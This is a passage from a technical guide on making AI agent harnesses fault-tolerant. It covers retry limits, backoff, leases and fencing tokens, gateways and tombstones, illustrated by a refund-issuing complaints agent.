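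| The outcome is unknown | Timeout; connection lost after sending; general server error | Resend with the original key, or find out what happened |

Retry software often treats unknown outcomes like harmless failures, because it sorts errors by whether another attempt is likely to succeed. AWS's *Retry behavior*, which covers the toolkits that programs use to call Amazon's cloud services, classes both failed address lookups and socket timeouts as "transient". A failed lookup means the request was never sent, but after a timeout, the request may or may not have been carried out. The toolkits wait at most 50 milliseconds before the first retry in either case.

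LangGraph also retries timeouts by default once a developer sets a retry policy, according to LangChain's *Fault tolerance*. Before each retry, it discards what the failed attempt wrote to the agent's state, but it can't reverse a refund that the payment service has already made.

An error code alone may not be enough to decide whether to retry. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), which draws mainly on building a desktop harness called Crewroom, notes that a model provider may return the same code for an overload, a short rate limit and a spent usage limit. A harness should wait a few seconds after an overload, wait about a minute after a short rate limit, and stop after a spent usage limit until the provider's stated reset time. If it treats all three alike, it can spend minutes retrying against a weekly limit. A harness can also give up too soon. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff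 with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, points out that an apparently permanent error can disappear as a recent change spreads through a system.

Agents sometimes retry a whole task instead of a single call. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of a tool-using agent, notes that this wastes effort when the cause of the failure persists, such as a missing file, because the model learns nothing new. The failed attempt also stays in the model's context and can mislead the next one. *Why Retrying Fails* shows mathematically that clearing the context first reduces the number of attempts needed. For work with side effects, however, clearing everything would remove the earlier requests and their keys, which the model needs to reuse them, so the harness should keep those entries even if it clears the rest.

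### Waiting between attempts

Immediate retries can prolong the overload that caused them. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability, describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second but receives 10,100. It rejects the extra 100, and a second later the clients resend them along with 10,100 new requests. The server now receives 10,200 and rejects 200, and the excess keeps growing.

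Exponential backoff doubles the wait after each failure. Jitter randomises the wait so that clients that failed together do not all return together. The AWS toolkits combine the two:

delay = r × min(C, b × 2ᵏ)

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1, b is the base delay, C is the longest allowed delay, and k is the number of retries already made. AWS sets C to 20 seconds. It sets b to 0.05 seconds for transient errors and 1 second for rate limits. A rate-limited request therefore waits up to 1 second before the first retry, up to 2 before the second and up to 4 before the third.

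Backoff gives a brief fault time to pass, but the toolkits' default waits are far too short to outlast most late commits. After a transient error, the two default retries add about 75 milliseconds of delay in total, while the delayed requests in LIMBO took effect after 40 seconds or more.

### Default limits

Backoff slows retries but doesn't end them, so the number of attempts needs its own limit. Defaults vary widely. Temporal retries a failed activity indefinitely, while the agent framework Strands Agents allows six attempts at each model call, according to its *Retry Strategies* documentation.

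| Software | What it repeats | Attempts, including the first | Base wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Failed activity | No limit | 1 s | 100 s |
| AWS toolkits | Failed request | 3 | 0.05 s or 1 s | 20 s |
| LangGraph, once a developer sets a policy | Failed node | 3 | 0.5 s | 128 s |
| Strands Agents | Failed model call | 6 | 4 s | 128 s |

The AWS values became the default on November 10, 2026, according to the AWS Developer Tools Blog, though not yet in every toolkit.

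Under Temporal's default, an activity that always failed immediately would run about 870 times a day. That may be acceptable for an idempotent activity during an outage, but not for the shop's refund. Temporal generally recommends limiting the total time spent on retries, and limiting the number of attempts when each one costs money. Cadence, another workflow engine, rejects any retry policy that has neither a maximum number of attempts nor an expiry time. This is safer because a developer can't leave retries unlimited by accident.

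### How retries multiply

Several layers of software may each retry the same failure. In Google's example, a browser script, a frontend server and a backend server each make up to four attempts. Every attempt at one layer can trigger four at the next, so one click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to a database that is already overloaded. The Amazon Builders' Library describes five layers that multiply the load by 243, or 3⁵, which assumes three attempts per layer. If a setting of "3" means three retries after the first attempt, the total is 4⁵, or 1,024.

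The same thing happens in agent harnesses. In Crewroom, Joshi found that the request code makes up to three attempts in each of six rounds, for up to 18 in total. The harness limits rounds and total time, but the two limits were inconsistent. In one test, it stopped retrying after about 260 seconds while the screen still showed a ten-minute deadline.

Pydantic's documentation for its agent framework warns that retries in a model provider's client library multiply with those in the network layer below it. If each makes three attempts, one model request can become nine on the network. The framework's default limit of 50 requests per run counts model responses, so it doesn't include the extra attempts. The model can also retry. When the client library runs out of attempts, the model receives the error and may call the tool again, which resets the library's count.

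Amazon usually retries at only one layer. Temporal's *AI Engineering Patterns* does the same by turning off retries in OpenAI's client library and leaving them to Temporal. For calls with side effects, the layer that retries should be the one that saves the request and its key, because hidden retries in a client library can cause duplicates, as they did in Li's tests.

A shared deadline limits the total time across all layers. If the first layer allows 30 seconds and uses 7, it gives the next layer a deadline 23 seconds away. Google recommends this mainly to avoid wasted work, but it could also help the harness check whether a refund went through. If the payment service checked the deadline as it committed each refund, no refund could commit late, and the harness would know how long to wait before reading back the result.

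### Retry budgets

Even with a ceiling of three attempts per call, 1,000 failing calls can become 3,000. A retry budget limits the combined retries of a whole process or service. Google gives the example of 60 retries a minute per process, and the limit suggested in slides from a 2018 USENIX conference is 10% of outgoing requests. Once the budget runs out, further failures go back to the caller without a retry.

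The AWS toolkits limit retries with a token budget. Each client starts with 500 tokens and uses 14 for a retry after a transient error or 5 after a rate limit. A successful retry returns the tokens it used, and a request that succeeds the first time adds one token, up to the maximum. In a complete outage, a full budget covers 35 retries after transient errors. After that, each request gets a single attempt until successes refill the budget. Processes do not share tokens, so ten agents in separate processes have ten budgets, and a restarted process begins with a full one.

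A circuit breaker is stricter because it also blocks first attempts once errors pass a threshold. Amazon prefers token budgets because circuit breakers are hard to test and can delay recovery. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) proposes a budget that changes with the failure rate. This budget has five settings to tune instead of one. The paper finds the case for it strongest where requests pass through many layers, and a team with a few agents probably doesn't need it.

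### Limits per call, per run and per restart

| Limit | What it counts | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Per call | Attempts at one request | A service that keeps failing |
| Per run | Model queries, money or time | An agent that keeps trying new approaches |
| Per restart | Times the harness has resumed the same run | A run that keeps crashing its process |

The limits have to be separate because an agent can stay within one while breaking another. For example, an agent that tries 200 different tool calls once each never reaches a limit on attempts per call.

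Limits on whole runs are often off by default. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents lets an agent run until the model finishes, unless the developer limits its turns or spending. Docker's *Budget* describes optional limits on a run's spending, tokens and working time, none of which are set by default. Spending limits are also approximate. Anthropic's toolkit counts a response's cost only when the response arrives, so a run can exceed its limit by the cost of that response and of any work still under way in its subagents.

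A run limit can interrupt an agent between two side effects. If the complaints agent reaches its turn limit just after issuing the refund, the customer has the money but no email, and the ticket is still open. The harness should save that state as it would for any other planned stop.

*LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of agents that search the web, sets separate limits for different kinds of recovery. It uses a retry setting of five for model requests, allows two attempts for a failed process, and permits three automatic resumes from a checkpoint. It passes web tool errors to the model instead of retrying the tools automatically. According to the paper, the recovery layers may overlap, so these settings do not give a simple limit on the total number of attempts.

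### Keeping count across restarts

The harness has to save its attempt count with the job. Suppose a damaged photo attached to a complaint crashes the agent's process. If the harness keeps the count in memory, every new process starts from zero and never reaches the ceiling. In Temporal, the central service tracks attempts, so the count does not depend on any one worker. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* describes a similar approach for interrupted agents, in which each incident has a stable identifier and its recovery attempts are numbered.

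The harness also has to count each attempt before making it. If it counted the attempt only afterward, a crash during the attempt would leave the count unchanged, and the photo could crash one process after another. Beampipe is a system that submits data-processing jobs to computing clusters. In its documentation, *Failure, retry, and cancellation* describes a safe order, in which a single database transaction checks that no earlier work is still active, raises the retry count, records the reason and queues the retry. Beampipe also tells operators not to resubmit a job while its submission is uncertain, even if retries remain.

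A harness that counts each attempt before making it can count one that never happened. As with the one-time approvals in *Agent libOS*, the harness can restore the attempt to the retry allowance only if the journal proves that sending had not begun. Waiting need not count either. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has documented a rule that time in a healthy queue does not count toward the limit on failed starts. Restored attempts need their own limit, because a configuration error that stops every request before it is sent would otherwise cause an endless loop.

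### Dead-letter queues and crash-loop breakers

Google uses the term "Query of Death" for a request whose contents crash the process that handles it. If such a job returns to the queue after each crash, it can bring down every worker in turn. To prevent this, the harness moves any job that reaches its retry ceiling to a dead-letter queue, which workers do not process automatically. Other jobs continue while a person examines the bad one. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* also recommends review queues for persistent failures, and warns that retrying permanent errors delays the person who could fix them.

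Moving a job out of the dead-letter queue is another retry. If an engineer fixes the photo bug and resubmits 200 complaints at once, any job that crashed after issuing a refund could pay the customer twice. Each queue entry should therefore include the original requests, their keys, the time of every attempt and the last known outcome. The harness also needs a lasting record that it stopped retrying the job, so that a later restart does not revive it.

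A crash-loop breaker limits restarts of the process itself. Bernstein, which supervises agent sessions, waits half a second before the first restart and adds half a second to the wait each time, up to five seconds. If a session uses all its allowed restarts within a rolling period, the next failure parks it. Bernstein then publishes one event with the last error and will not start the session until someone resumes it. A session that stays up long enough regains its full allowance of restarts.

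A restart limit over a rolling period can miss a slow loop. Suppose the limit is five restarts in ten minutes, and the complaints agent crashes every three minutes, just after sending an email. No ten-minute period contains more than four restarts, so the breaker never trips and the customer gets 20 emails an hour. A limit on the total number of restarts for each job would stop this.

Cloudflare can stop recovery when a run makes no progress for too long, uses too many attempts or does too much work in total. Developers can also add their own rule, such as a limit on cost. An agent that keeps sending the same email could appear to make progress each time. The limit on total work would catch this, but it is off by default.

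## Leases and fencing: who owns interrupted work

When a worker process stops responding, its supervisor has to decide when another worker may take over the run. Two workers may handle the same complaint if the supervisor reassigns the run too early, but a crash leaves the customer waiting indefinitely if it never does. Many systems time the takeover with a lease, a claim on the run that expires unless its holder renews it.

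### How a lease works

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period ...". The paper proposes leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A workstation might obtain a ten-second lease on a program file. During those ten seconds, it can use its copy without contacting the server, and the server accepts no change to the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation becomes unreachable, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows the change.

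Agent systems apply the same idea to jobs:

1. **Claim.** A worker records its name and an expiry time on the job, in a single database step that only one worker can complete.
2. **Renewal.** While it works, the worker keeps moving the expiry time forward with a regular signal called a heartbeat.
3. **Expiry.** If the worker crashes, the heartbeats stop and the expiry time passes.
4. **Takeover.** A cleanup process, often called a reaper, finds the expired lease and makes the job available to other workers.

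The worker should treat its lease as shorter than the supervisor does, because the grant takes time to arrive and their clocks may differ. Gray and Cheriton subtract allowances for both from the holder's term. If a five-minute lease takes 2 seconds to arrive and the clocks may differ by 3 seconds, the worker should stop relying on it after 4 minutes and 55 seconds. Without this margin, a slow worker clock or a fast supervisor clock could leave the worker acting on a lease that the supervisor has already reassigned. The opposite clock errors only cause extra renewals.

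A restarted supervisor also has to honour the leases it granted before it crashed. If it kept them only in memory, it can wait for the longest term it ever grants before reassigning anything. If it kept the expiry times in a database, it can continue immediately.

### How long a lease should last

A worker that crashes just after a renewal holds up its job for the full length of the lease, so a shorter lease speeds recovery. But if the lease is shorter than the worker's longest normal gap between renewals, the supervisor will take jobs from workers that are merely slow.

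For Gray and Cheriton, the main drawback of shorter leases was more renewal messages. They estimated that a ten-second lease cut consistency traffic for unshared files to 10% of its level without leases, and that longer leases reduced it little further. For an agent, a renewal uses very few resources compared with a query to a model. The main drawback of a short lease is the risk of a false takeover, in which a job is reassigned while its original worker is still running.

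Model queries vary so much in duration that they make false takeovers likely. *Token Coherence* (2026), a design for agents that edit shared documents, gives an agent 30 seconds by default to commit a change. If the model is still generating text when the time runs out, the system treats the agent's lock as abandoned and discards a valid edit. The paper offers no formula for a safe limit because that would require modeling how response times vary.

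A separate process can send the heartbeats so that a long query does not interrupt them. Cyclium, a package for the Elixir programming language, does this and by default renews each claim after a third of its term, which leaves time to retry if a renewal fails. But these heartbeats show only that the process is running, so if the work hangs, the renewals continue and no other worker takes over. If a worker instead renews only between steps, a long step looks like a crash. The best arrangement is probably to send heartbeats from a separate process and set a time limit on each step.

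### How one lease allows two refunds

Suppose the complaints agent runs on worker A, which holds a five-minute lease and renews it only between steps. One model query takes six minutes.

| Time | Worker A | Worker B | Refunds made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Claims the complaint until 12:05:00 and queries the model | | 0 |
| 12:05:00 | Still waiting when its lease expires | | 0 |
| 12:05:10 | Still waiting | Claims the complaint | 0 |
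| 12:05:40 | Still waiting | Refunds $150 | 1 |
| 12:06:00 | Receives the model's request for a refund | Emails the customer | 1 |
| 12:06:01 | Refunds $150 | | 2 |

The lease worked as designed, since the supervisor never recorded two holders at once. The customer still received $300, because the payment service had no information about the lease. In Gray and Cheriton's system, the server that granted the leases also stored the files, so it could delay a conflicting write. The supervisor can't control the payment service this way by granting a lease on a complaint.

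Worker A should have checked its lease before sending the refund. The check would have prevented this duplicate, but a last-moment check cannot prevent every duplicate, as Kleppmann (2016) explains in an essay on distributed locks. A process can pause between checking the lease and sending the request, for example while its language runtime reclaims memory, and such pauses have occasionally lasted several minutes. The network can also delay the request. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late. If worker A checks its lease at 12:04:58, finds two seconds left and sends the refund, a delay of that length means the request could reach the payment service at 12:06:28.

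Killing worker A before the takeover doesn't stop a request it has already sent, and a supervisor that has lost contact with a worker may be unable to kill it. The documentation for etcd, a service that many systems use to coordinate processes, warns that a lease-based lock generally can't guarantee that only one process acts at a time.

Whether a lease alone is enough depends on the job. Kleppmann separates locks that save effort from locks that protect correctness. If two workers summarise the same document, the operator only pays for an extra model query, so a lease is enough. Kleppmann puts a duplicate email notification in the same category. A duplicate refund is a correctness problem, so preventing it takes more than a lease.

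### Fencing tokens

Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that rises each time a worker obtains the lease. Worker A receives 33 and worker B receives 34, and each attaches its number to every write. Once the storage service has processed a write numbered 34, it rejects any write numbered 33. The length of worker A's pause does not matter, because the service no longer relies on A to know the time.

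This rule protects a file better than it protects a refund. Suppose A's delayed request, numbered 33, arrives after B has taken over but before B has sent anything. The service has not yet received request 34, so it accepts A's refund. It then accepts B's refund too, because the numbers arrived in rising order, and the customer ends up with $300. If A and B had been writing a file instead, B's version would have replaced A's.

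To prevent this, the takeover first has to register the new number with the service, so that the service rejects A's requests from then on. B then has to find out what A did before the takeover. If B checks before the number is registered, A can still make a refund between the check and the registration.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) makes the same distinction between the two jobs. It uses ownership numbers to keep out an earlier owner, but never as evidence that the earlier owner's action didn't happen. Worker B therefore inherits any unknown outcome from A, and it needs A's journal and a way to resolve the entries without results.

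Kleppmann was criticising Redlock, a locking algorithm for the database Redis that depends on accurate clocks and does not issue a rising number with each lock. Redlock grants a lock to any client that obtains it from three of five servers. If the clock on one of those three jumps forward, that server can release the lock early. A second client can then obtain the lock from that server and the remaining two, so both clients hold it. Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), defended the algorithm as safe in practice. According to his *The Redlock Algorithm*, both sides agree that fencing tokens give stronger guarantees when the protected resource supports them.

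### A lease is not write authority

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* applies this reasoning to agents with the rule that "a lease is not write authority". A lease determines who should be working on a job now, but a service needs a separate mechanism to determine whose writes to accept.

Each job carries an ownership epoch, which serves as a fencing token. The epoch rises each time the job moves to a different worker and stays the same when the current worker retries. Every protected target must reject writes from an earlier epoch, even if the earlier worker is still working normally. The job's own record must reject them too, or a late "finished" update from worker A could close a complaint that worker B is still handling.

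The check has to happen at the target or at a gateway directly in front of it. If a supervisor checks before handing out work, the check is too early because it relies on the supervisor's information about which workers are alive, which is wrong in these cases. A write that passes the check can still be incorrect, so Worker B's refund must also go through the shop's normal validation.

For a modest number of workers, one durable database can hold the epochs, as long as the record survives the failure of any worker. Support for the rule comes from reasoning and from older systems such as Google's lock service Chubby, whose clients passed a lock's generation number to the servers they used. A team can test its system by pausing a worker until its lease expires, letting a replacement act, and resuming the first worker. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends restarting the supervisor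 while work is under way.

### When the outside service checks no token

Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!* argues that locking across machines works only if every component takes part. Payment and email services rarely do, since they seldom have a field for a customer's fencing token. Some services offer similar protection through features built for other purposes. For example, the shop's ticket system can make a change conditional on the ticket's version number, so worker A's request to close version 7 fails if worker B has already changed the ticket. The shop needs a substitute for fencing tokens when it issues refunds or sends emails.

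One substitute is a gateway, a single program that holds the payment credentials and sends every refund. Each worker includes its epoch with its request, and the gateway compares that epoch with the current one in the database. The workers must have no other route to the payment service, or a replaced worker could bypass the check.

*LeaseGuard* (2026) tested such a check, a program that decides whether one agent may displace another's work, and its decisions took 0.086 milliseconds on average. In the tests, an early version accepted any request that carried the right task identifier, so an agent with a forged identifier could displace the rightful holder. The next version also checked the agent's identity and refused the same request. However, both versions allowed a destructive operation against a healthy holder that had missed a renewal. A gateway can enforce the supervisor's decision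 about who owns a job, but it can't correct a mistaken takeover.

A gateway can also forward a refund request from worker A just before the takeover, so it should save each request under the name of the operation before forwarding it. If worker B then requests the same refund and A's saved request has no result, the gateway holds B's request until someone resolves A's. The outcome of A's request is still unknown, but a single program has both requests.

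If the service accepts idempotency keys, the other substitute is a key that both workers share. It must not include the worker's name or the epoch, because either would change the key at every takeover, and the service would treat worker B's refund as new.

| What worker A does | Result with a shared key | Result with a gateway that checks epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the same refund after B has made it | The service returns the stored result | The gateway refuses |
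| Requests a different amount after B's refund | The service returns an error | The gateway refuses |
| Sends an email that B would not have sent | The email goes out | The gateway refuses |
| Requests the refund before the takeover, and the request arrives late | One refund, whichever request arrives first | The gateway cannot recall it |

A key prevents repeats of one operation, and a gateway stops a replaced worker from doing anything further. Payments are worth protecting with both. With only a key, worker A would receive "refunded $150" and continue to the email as if it still owned the complaint.

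### Three agent systems

Gas City publishes Beads, a work tracker for coding agents. Its *Recover Agent Work After a Crash* describes a five-minute lease, which the worker renews with a command. Marcus, which runs many agents in parallel, treats any tool call that identifies the agent as a renewal (*Resilience and Task Recovery System*). The third system is Netresearch's extension that adds language models to the website software TYPO3. *ADR-104* (2026) describes its recovery design.

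| | Gas City | Marcus | TYPO3 extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | 5 minutes | 1 to 2 minutes, depending on progress | 15 minutes |
| What renews it | A heartbeat command | Any tool call that identifies the agent | Each step of the run |
| Further delay before takeover | 10 minutes by default | 15 to 30 seconds, then a check of the agent's usual pace | Until the reaper next runs |
| After six minutes of silence | The worker keeps the job | The worker usually loses the job | The worker keeps the job |
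| What happens to a replaced worker | Its next heartbeat fails | It gets a new lease when it reports progress | Its next renewal fails and it stops |

Gas City accepts slow recovery to keep false takeovers rare. In its example, an agent's session dies at 10:27 and a replacement starts at 10:31. If the last heartbeat came at 10:27, the lease expires at 10:32 and the replacement cannot take the job until 10:42. Leases exist only on the copy of the database that granted them, so two machines with separate copies could each claim the same job. Teams using several machines therefore need a shared server. According to Beads' *bd heartbeat*, only the current owner can renew a lease, so a failed heartbeat is a replaced worker's signal to stop. A stalled worker won't receive that signal until it next tries to renew.

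Marcus recovers much faster. In its example, an agent dies 55 seconds into a job and Marcus releases the job two minutes later. To limit false takeovers, Marcus varies the lease with the agent's progress. A job with no updates gets a 60-second lease plus 20 seconds of grace, while one between 25% and 75% complete gets 120 seconds plus 30. When that time runs out, Marcus waits longer if the agent's silence is still within 1.5 times the median gap between its progress updates.

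This check works for agents that are consistently slow, but less well for an agent whose steps are usually short and occasionally very long, which is common when a model sometimes reasons at length. Worker A, silent for six minutes, would keep its job only if its median gap were at least four minutes.

Marcus also responds to a false takeover in an unusual way, by creating a new lease for an agent that reports progress after losing its old one. If another agent has claimed the job in the meantime, both could end up working on it, although the documentation describes the worst outcome as a job that briefly appears unassigned. For coding, the damage is limited because each agent works on its own branch and a replacement starts by merging the earlier agent's commits. The rule would be a poor choice for refunds, where the replaced worker should stop.

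The reaper can fail too. Marcus's documentation describes a fault in which the reaper starts in the wrong part of the server and never runs, so dead agents keep their leases forever. Operators should therefore monitor the reaper as well as the workers.

Netresearch's TYPO3 extension guards most carefully against races between a reaper and a slow worker. Suppose the reaper searches for expired leases and finds worker A's, but worker A finishes its step and renews the lease before the reaper acts. If the reaper relied on its earlier search, it would take the job from a live worker. The extension's reaper avoids this by repeating the expiry condition inside the database update that releases the job. Because the lease is no longer expired, the update changes nothing and worker A continues.

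Renewal uses the same technique. The worker's update applies only if the run is still active and still carries that worker's name. If the update changes no row, the worker no longer owns the run, so it stops without recording a final status. The worker also renews before it saves each step, so a replaced worker can't add entries to the new owner's history.

These conditions protect the extension's own database, but a worker that loses its lease mid-step can still send a refund before its next renewal. An agent that handles payments would therefore still need a gateway or a shared key.

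### Runs that wait for a person

A run waiting for a manager's approval sends no heartbeats, so it can look dead to a reaper. The supervisor might then give the run to another worker, which would ask the manager the same question again. Keeping a worker alive just to send heartbeats avoids this, but it ties up the worker for hours and fails if the worker restarts.

It is better to record the wait for approval as a separate state in which no worker holds a lease. Laravel Clutch, an agent harness for the web framework Laravel, marks such a run as awaiting approval and lets the worker exit. When the decision arrives, the run resumes from its checkpoint. The worker that picks it up should make a new claim with a new epoch, so that any earlier worker stays locked out.

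In the TYPO3 extension, runs that a user starts interactively and the segments that follow an approval hold no lease, and the reaper skips them. An interactive run that its user has abandoned so stays in the database until a cleanup job deletes it because of its age. A waiting run therefore needs its own deadline, based on how long people take to answer rather than how long a worker can go without renewing its lease. Netresearch's *ADR-102* lists a dedicated waiting state among its planned additions.

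### Results that arrive after a takeover

A worker may still finish its job and report a result after it has been replaced. Foojay's *When an agent dies after saying yes* (2026) describes a dispatcher that assigns jobs such as extracting text from a PDF. Each worker estimates how long its job will take, and the dispatcher sets a deadline of twice the estimate plus 30 seconds, so a job estimated at two seconds gets 34. The dispatcher saves the deadline in the database so that it survives a restart.

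Each assignment also increases an attempt number, which the worker receives with the job. The dispatcher accepts a result only if the job is still assigned to that worker under that attempt number, and it checks this in the same database statement that records the result. Checking the worker's name alone would not be enough, because a job can return to a worker that lost it earlier, and both attempts would then have the same name.

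In the first design, a restarted dispatcher looked for overdue jobs before reading the results that had arrived while it was down, so it ran finished jobs again. It now waits five seconds before its first search. If a result takes longer than that to read, the job still runs a second time, but the attempt number keeps the late result from counting.

The shop could discard a late text-extraction result and lose only some computing time. But with a late "refunded $150", the money has moved whether or not the harness accepts the result. The harness should not let that result close the complaint, but it should save the result in the job's journal and alert the current owner. If worker B has not yet made its own refund, the late result is evidence that B can skip it. If B has already paid, the result shows that the customer has received $300, which the shop might otherwise discover only in the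 payment service's next statement.

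## Tombstones: keeping finished and abandoned work from coming back

A tombstone is a durable record that a job is over, whether the harness finished it, canceled it or gave up on it. If the harness deletes the job's record instead, any copy that later turns up from a queue, a backup or a customer's browser looks like new work.

### Deleted data that returns

The term "tombstone" comes from replicated databases, which keep copies of the same data on several machines. *Tombstones*, part of the documentation for one such database, Apache Cassandra, describes a value stored on three machines. One machine goes offline, and the other two delete the value. When the offline machine returns, a repair process finds that only one machine has the value. The process cannot distinguish a deletion from a write that two machines missed, so it copies the value back to both. Cassandra uses the term "zombie"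 for deleted data that returns this way.

To prevent this, Cassandra records a deletion by writing a time-stamped marker that hides every older value. The repair then copies the marker to the third machine instead of restoring the value to the other two.

Markers take up disk space, so Cassandra can remove each one after a grace period, ten days by default. If a machine stays offline for longer than that, the deleted value can come back. Active Directory, the Windows system for managing user accounts, keeps its tombstones for 180 days by default and has the same weakness. Microsoft's *How to detect and remove lingering objects* gives the example of a server on a cruise ship that spends too long at sea. The document also describes a strict mode, in which a server that receives an update to an object it no longer has stops accepting changes to that part of the directory from the returning server.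 Without strict mode, it requests a full copy of the object, and the deleted object reappears.

### Four uses in agent systems

| Tombstone | What could revive the work without it |
|---|---|
| Receipt for a completed request | A client reconnects and resends a message because it never received the confirmation |
| Mark on work that failed too often | A queue delivers the job again, or a nightly scheduler starts a run for every open complaint |
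| Mark on work that a person cancelled | A restarted worker finds the task still queued, or a parent agent receives a subagent's result and continues |
| Mark on a used approval | A restored backup shows the approval as unused, or the agent obtains a new permit under the same approval |

An earlier version of OpenClaw kept receipts for messages sent from its browser interface. The browser held each message until the server confirmed that the agent had received it. If the connection dropped before then, the browser checked for a receipt when it reconnected and discarded a completed message instead of running it again. The result that a payment service stores under an idempotency key is also a receipt, but the service decides how long to keep it.

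A mark on failed work, like the one OpenClaw formerly put on conversations it could not recover, should be attached to the job itself. A dead-letter queue doesn't stop a scheduler that looks for open tickets from restarting a failed job, so the scheduler has to check the mark too.

### Cancellation that survives a restart

In Celery, a widely used Python package for background jobs, a restart can undo a cancellation. According to Celery's *Workers Guide*, cancelling a task sends a message to all the workers, and each adds the task to a list in memory of tasks to skip. New workers copy the list from those already running, but if all the workers restart together, the list is lost. If a manager at the shop cancelled a refund scheduled for 9 a.m. and an overnight update restarted every worker, the new workers would still make the refund in the morning.

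Operators can prevent this by telling each worker to save its list to a file. Once the list exceeds 50,000 tasks, cancellations expire after three hours. Celery also lets operators cancel every task with a particular label, but these cancellations never survive a restart. The file must also outlast the worker's container. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* found 166 agent systems that kept their state through a restart, but 11 of them lost it when the operator replaced the container, a common way to install a new version.

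Cancelling a run does not always stop work already under way. *Airlock* (2026), a study of how to contain failures among groups of agents, compares the controls in several frameworks. In AutoGen and OpenAI's Agents SDK, a cancellation can interrupt asynchronous tools, which regularly return control to the framework, but synchronous tools run to the end. In A2A, a protocol that agents use to assign each other tasks, the receiving agent attempts the cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed". If the manager cancels just as the complaints agent sends the refund, the customer may still receive the money.

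The harness should therefore immediately save the request to cancel, so that no worker starts another step even after a crash. It should record the job as cancelled only once it knows how the current step ended. Beampipe follows the second rule by asking the computing cluster to stop a job and changing its own record only after the cluster confirms.

A parent agent may also be waiting for the cancelled work. If it gave the refund to a subagent, the subagent's result could wake the parent after a restart, and the parent would then email the customer. OpenClaw handles this when a supervisor deliberately stops a whole deployment. The supervisor gives each deployment a token, which OpenClaw saves with every run. When OpenClaw starts under a different token, it does not resume the earlier runs, and results from their subagents do not wake a parent.

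### One approval, several permits

Some systems turn a person's approval into a single-use token that the agent presents with its request. Suppose a manager approves one $150 refund and the agent uses the token but never receives the reply. If the agent asks again, a system that records only which tokens have been used may issue a second token under the same approval, and the customer receives $300.

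In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents propose a high-risk action again when its outcome is uncertain. Across 10,152 runs, using 282 actions and models from three families, agents proposed an equivalent action again at a rate of 39.8%. The rate was 58% after a lost reply and 24% after a delegation or restart. These figures are for repeated proposals, not duplicated effects. The stronger models in Li's tests usually checked before repeating an action, so the rate probably varies widely between systems.

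Xu and colleagues propose keeping one permanent record for each combination of action and approval. A repeated request matches the existing record and receives no further allowance, whatever token it carries. The software marks the allowance as in use and attaches a fixed idempotency key before sending the request. In 12,000 trials in which the process was killed and restarted, no used approval became available again. No effect happened twice when the outside service supported idempotency keys, but duplicates still occurred when it didn't.

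One version gave the agent's software a signed copy of the permission, and the other kept everything on a server. Both prevented the same failures, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not the form of the token. The record has to be safe from a checkpoint restore, a point also made in *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent state.

### What makes a tombstone effective

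A tombstone and the event it records must be saved together, so that a crash cannot leave one without the other. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a service that stores its decisions on whether to allow an agent's tool calls. The service saved each decision in one database transaction and completed the idempotency record in another. If the decision was saved but the database's confirmation was lost, the service released the idempotency key and returned an error, so a retry could store a second decision. The researchers found this flaw by reading the code. They did not observe a duplicate, but the conditions for one arose once in their tests, when the database crashed just after saving a decision. Saving the decision and completing the idempotency record in the same transaction fixes the flaw.

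*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design that inserts a request's unique identifier in the same transaction as the change the request makes. If the transaction fails, neither is saved and a retry can proceed. A separate permanent record still ties the identifier to the request's contents, so a different request can never use it.

A transaction in the harness's own database can't include a refund made through an outside payment service, so the harness still needs its journal for the refund.

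The harness also has to check for a tombstone every way work can resume, including through the queue, the scheduler, the startup search for interrupted runs and the operator's resubmit button. The simplest way is to build the check into the database statement that lets a worker claim a job. If the check is separate, a manager could cancel the job between the check and the claim. A long job needs another check before each side effect.

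Older state must never overwrite the tombstone. If a worker loads a complaint marked "in progress" and the manager then cancels it, saving the worker's copy could erase the cancellation. Cassandra compares timestamps to decide which entry is newer, which depends on accurate clocks. A harness with a single database can instead accept a save only if the job's version number hasn't changed since the worker loaded it, and prevent ordinary updates from changing a final status. Older software is another risk. OpenClaw warned operators to settle pending deliveries before installing an earlier release, because some earlier releases could discard the records needed to settle them.

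If the shop restores last night's backup, it loses every tombstone written since then, and finished complaints look open again. When an operator restores an Active Directory server, the other servers can send it the tombstones it lacks, as long as they still have them. Microsoft's *Useful shelf life of a system-state backup of Active Directory*, which covers older versions of Windows, therefore limits a backup's useful life to the tombstone lifetime. The shop has no other servers to supply missing tombstones, so it should keep its tombstones in a separate store that a restore does not affect, or pause all agents after a restore and compare recent jobs with the payment and email services' records.

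### How long a tombstone must last

A tombstone must outlast the longest delay after which a copy of the request can return. Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, calculates this delay for payment software that processes a stream of orders and, after a crash, reprocesses everything since its last checkpoint:

H = c + p + d + r + δ(d + r) + Λ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
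| H | Greatest age an order can have when the software processes it again |
| c | Interval between checkpoints |
| p | Minimum pause between checkpoints |
| d | Longest time the software may stay down |
| r | Restart delay |
| δ(d + r) | Time needed to clear the orders that built up during the outage; Sharma sets δ to 1 |
| Λ | Longest delay before an order arrives from its source |

In Sharma's example, the software saves a checkpoint every 60 seconds, takes 30 seconds to restart and has never been down for more than 45 minutes. H is about an hour and a half, so a key that lasts 24 hours is long enough.

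Teams can easily miss a key that expires too soon, because the numbers they need to compare are in different places. The payment service's documentation states how long it keeps keys, configuration files contain the checkpoint interval, and the longest expected outage may appear only in the operations team's notes. Sharma generated 630 sample configurations and built a program to check them. Of the program's 305 findings about durations, 210 required information from three files.

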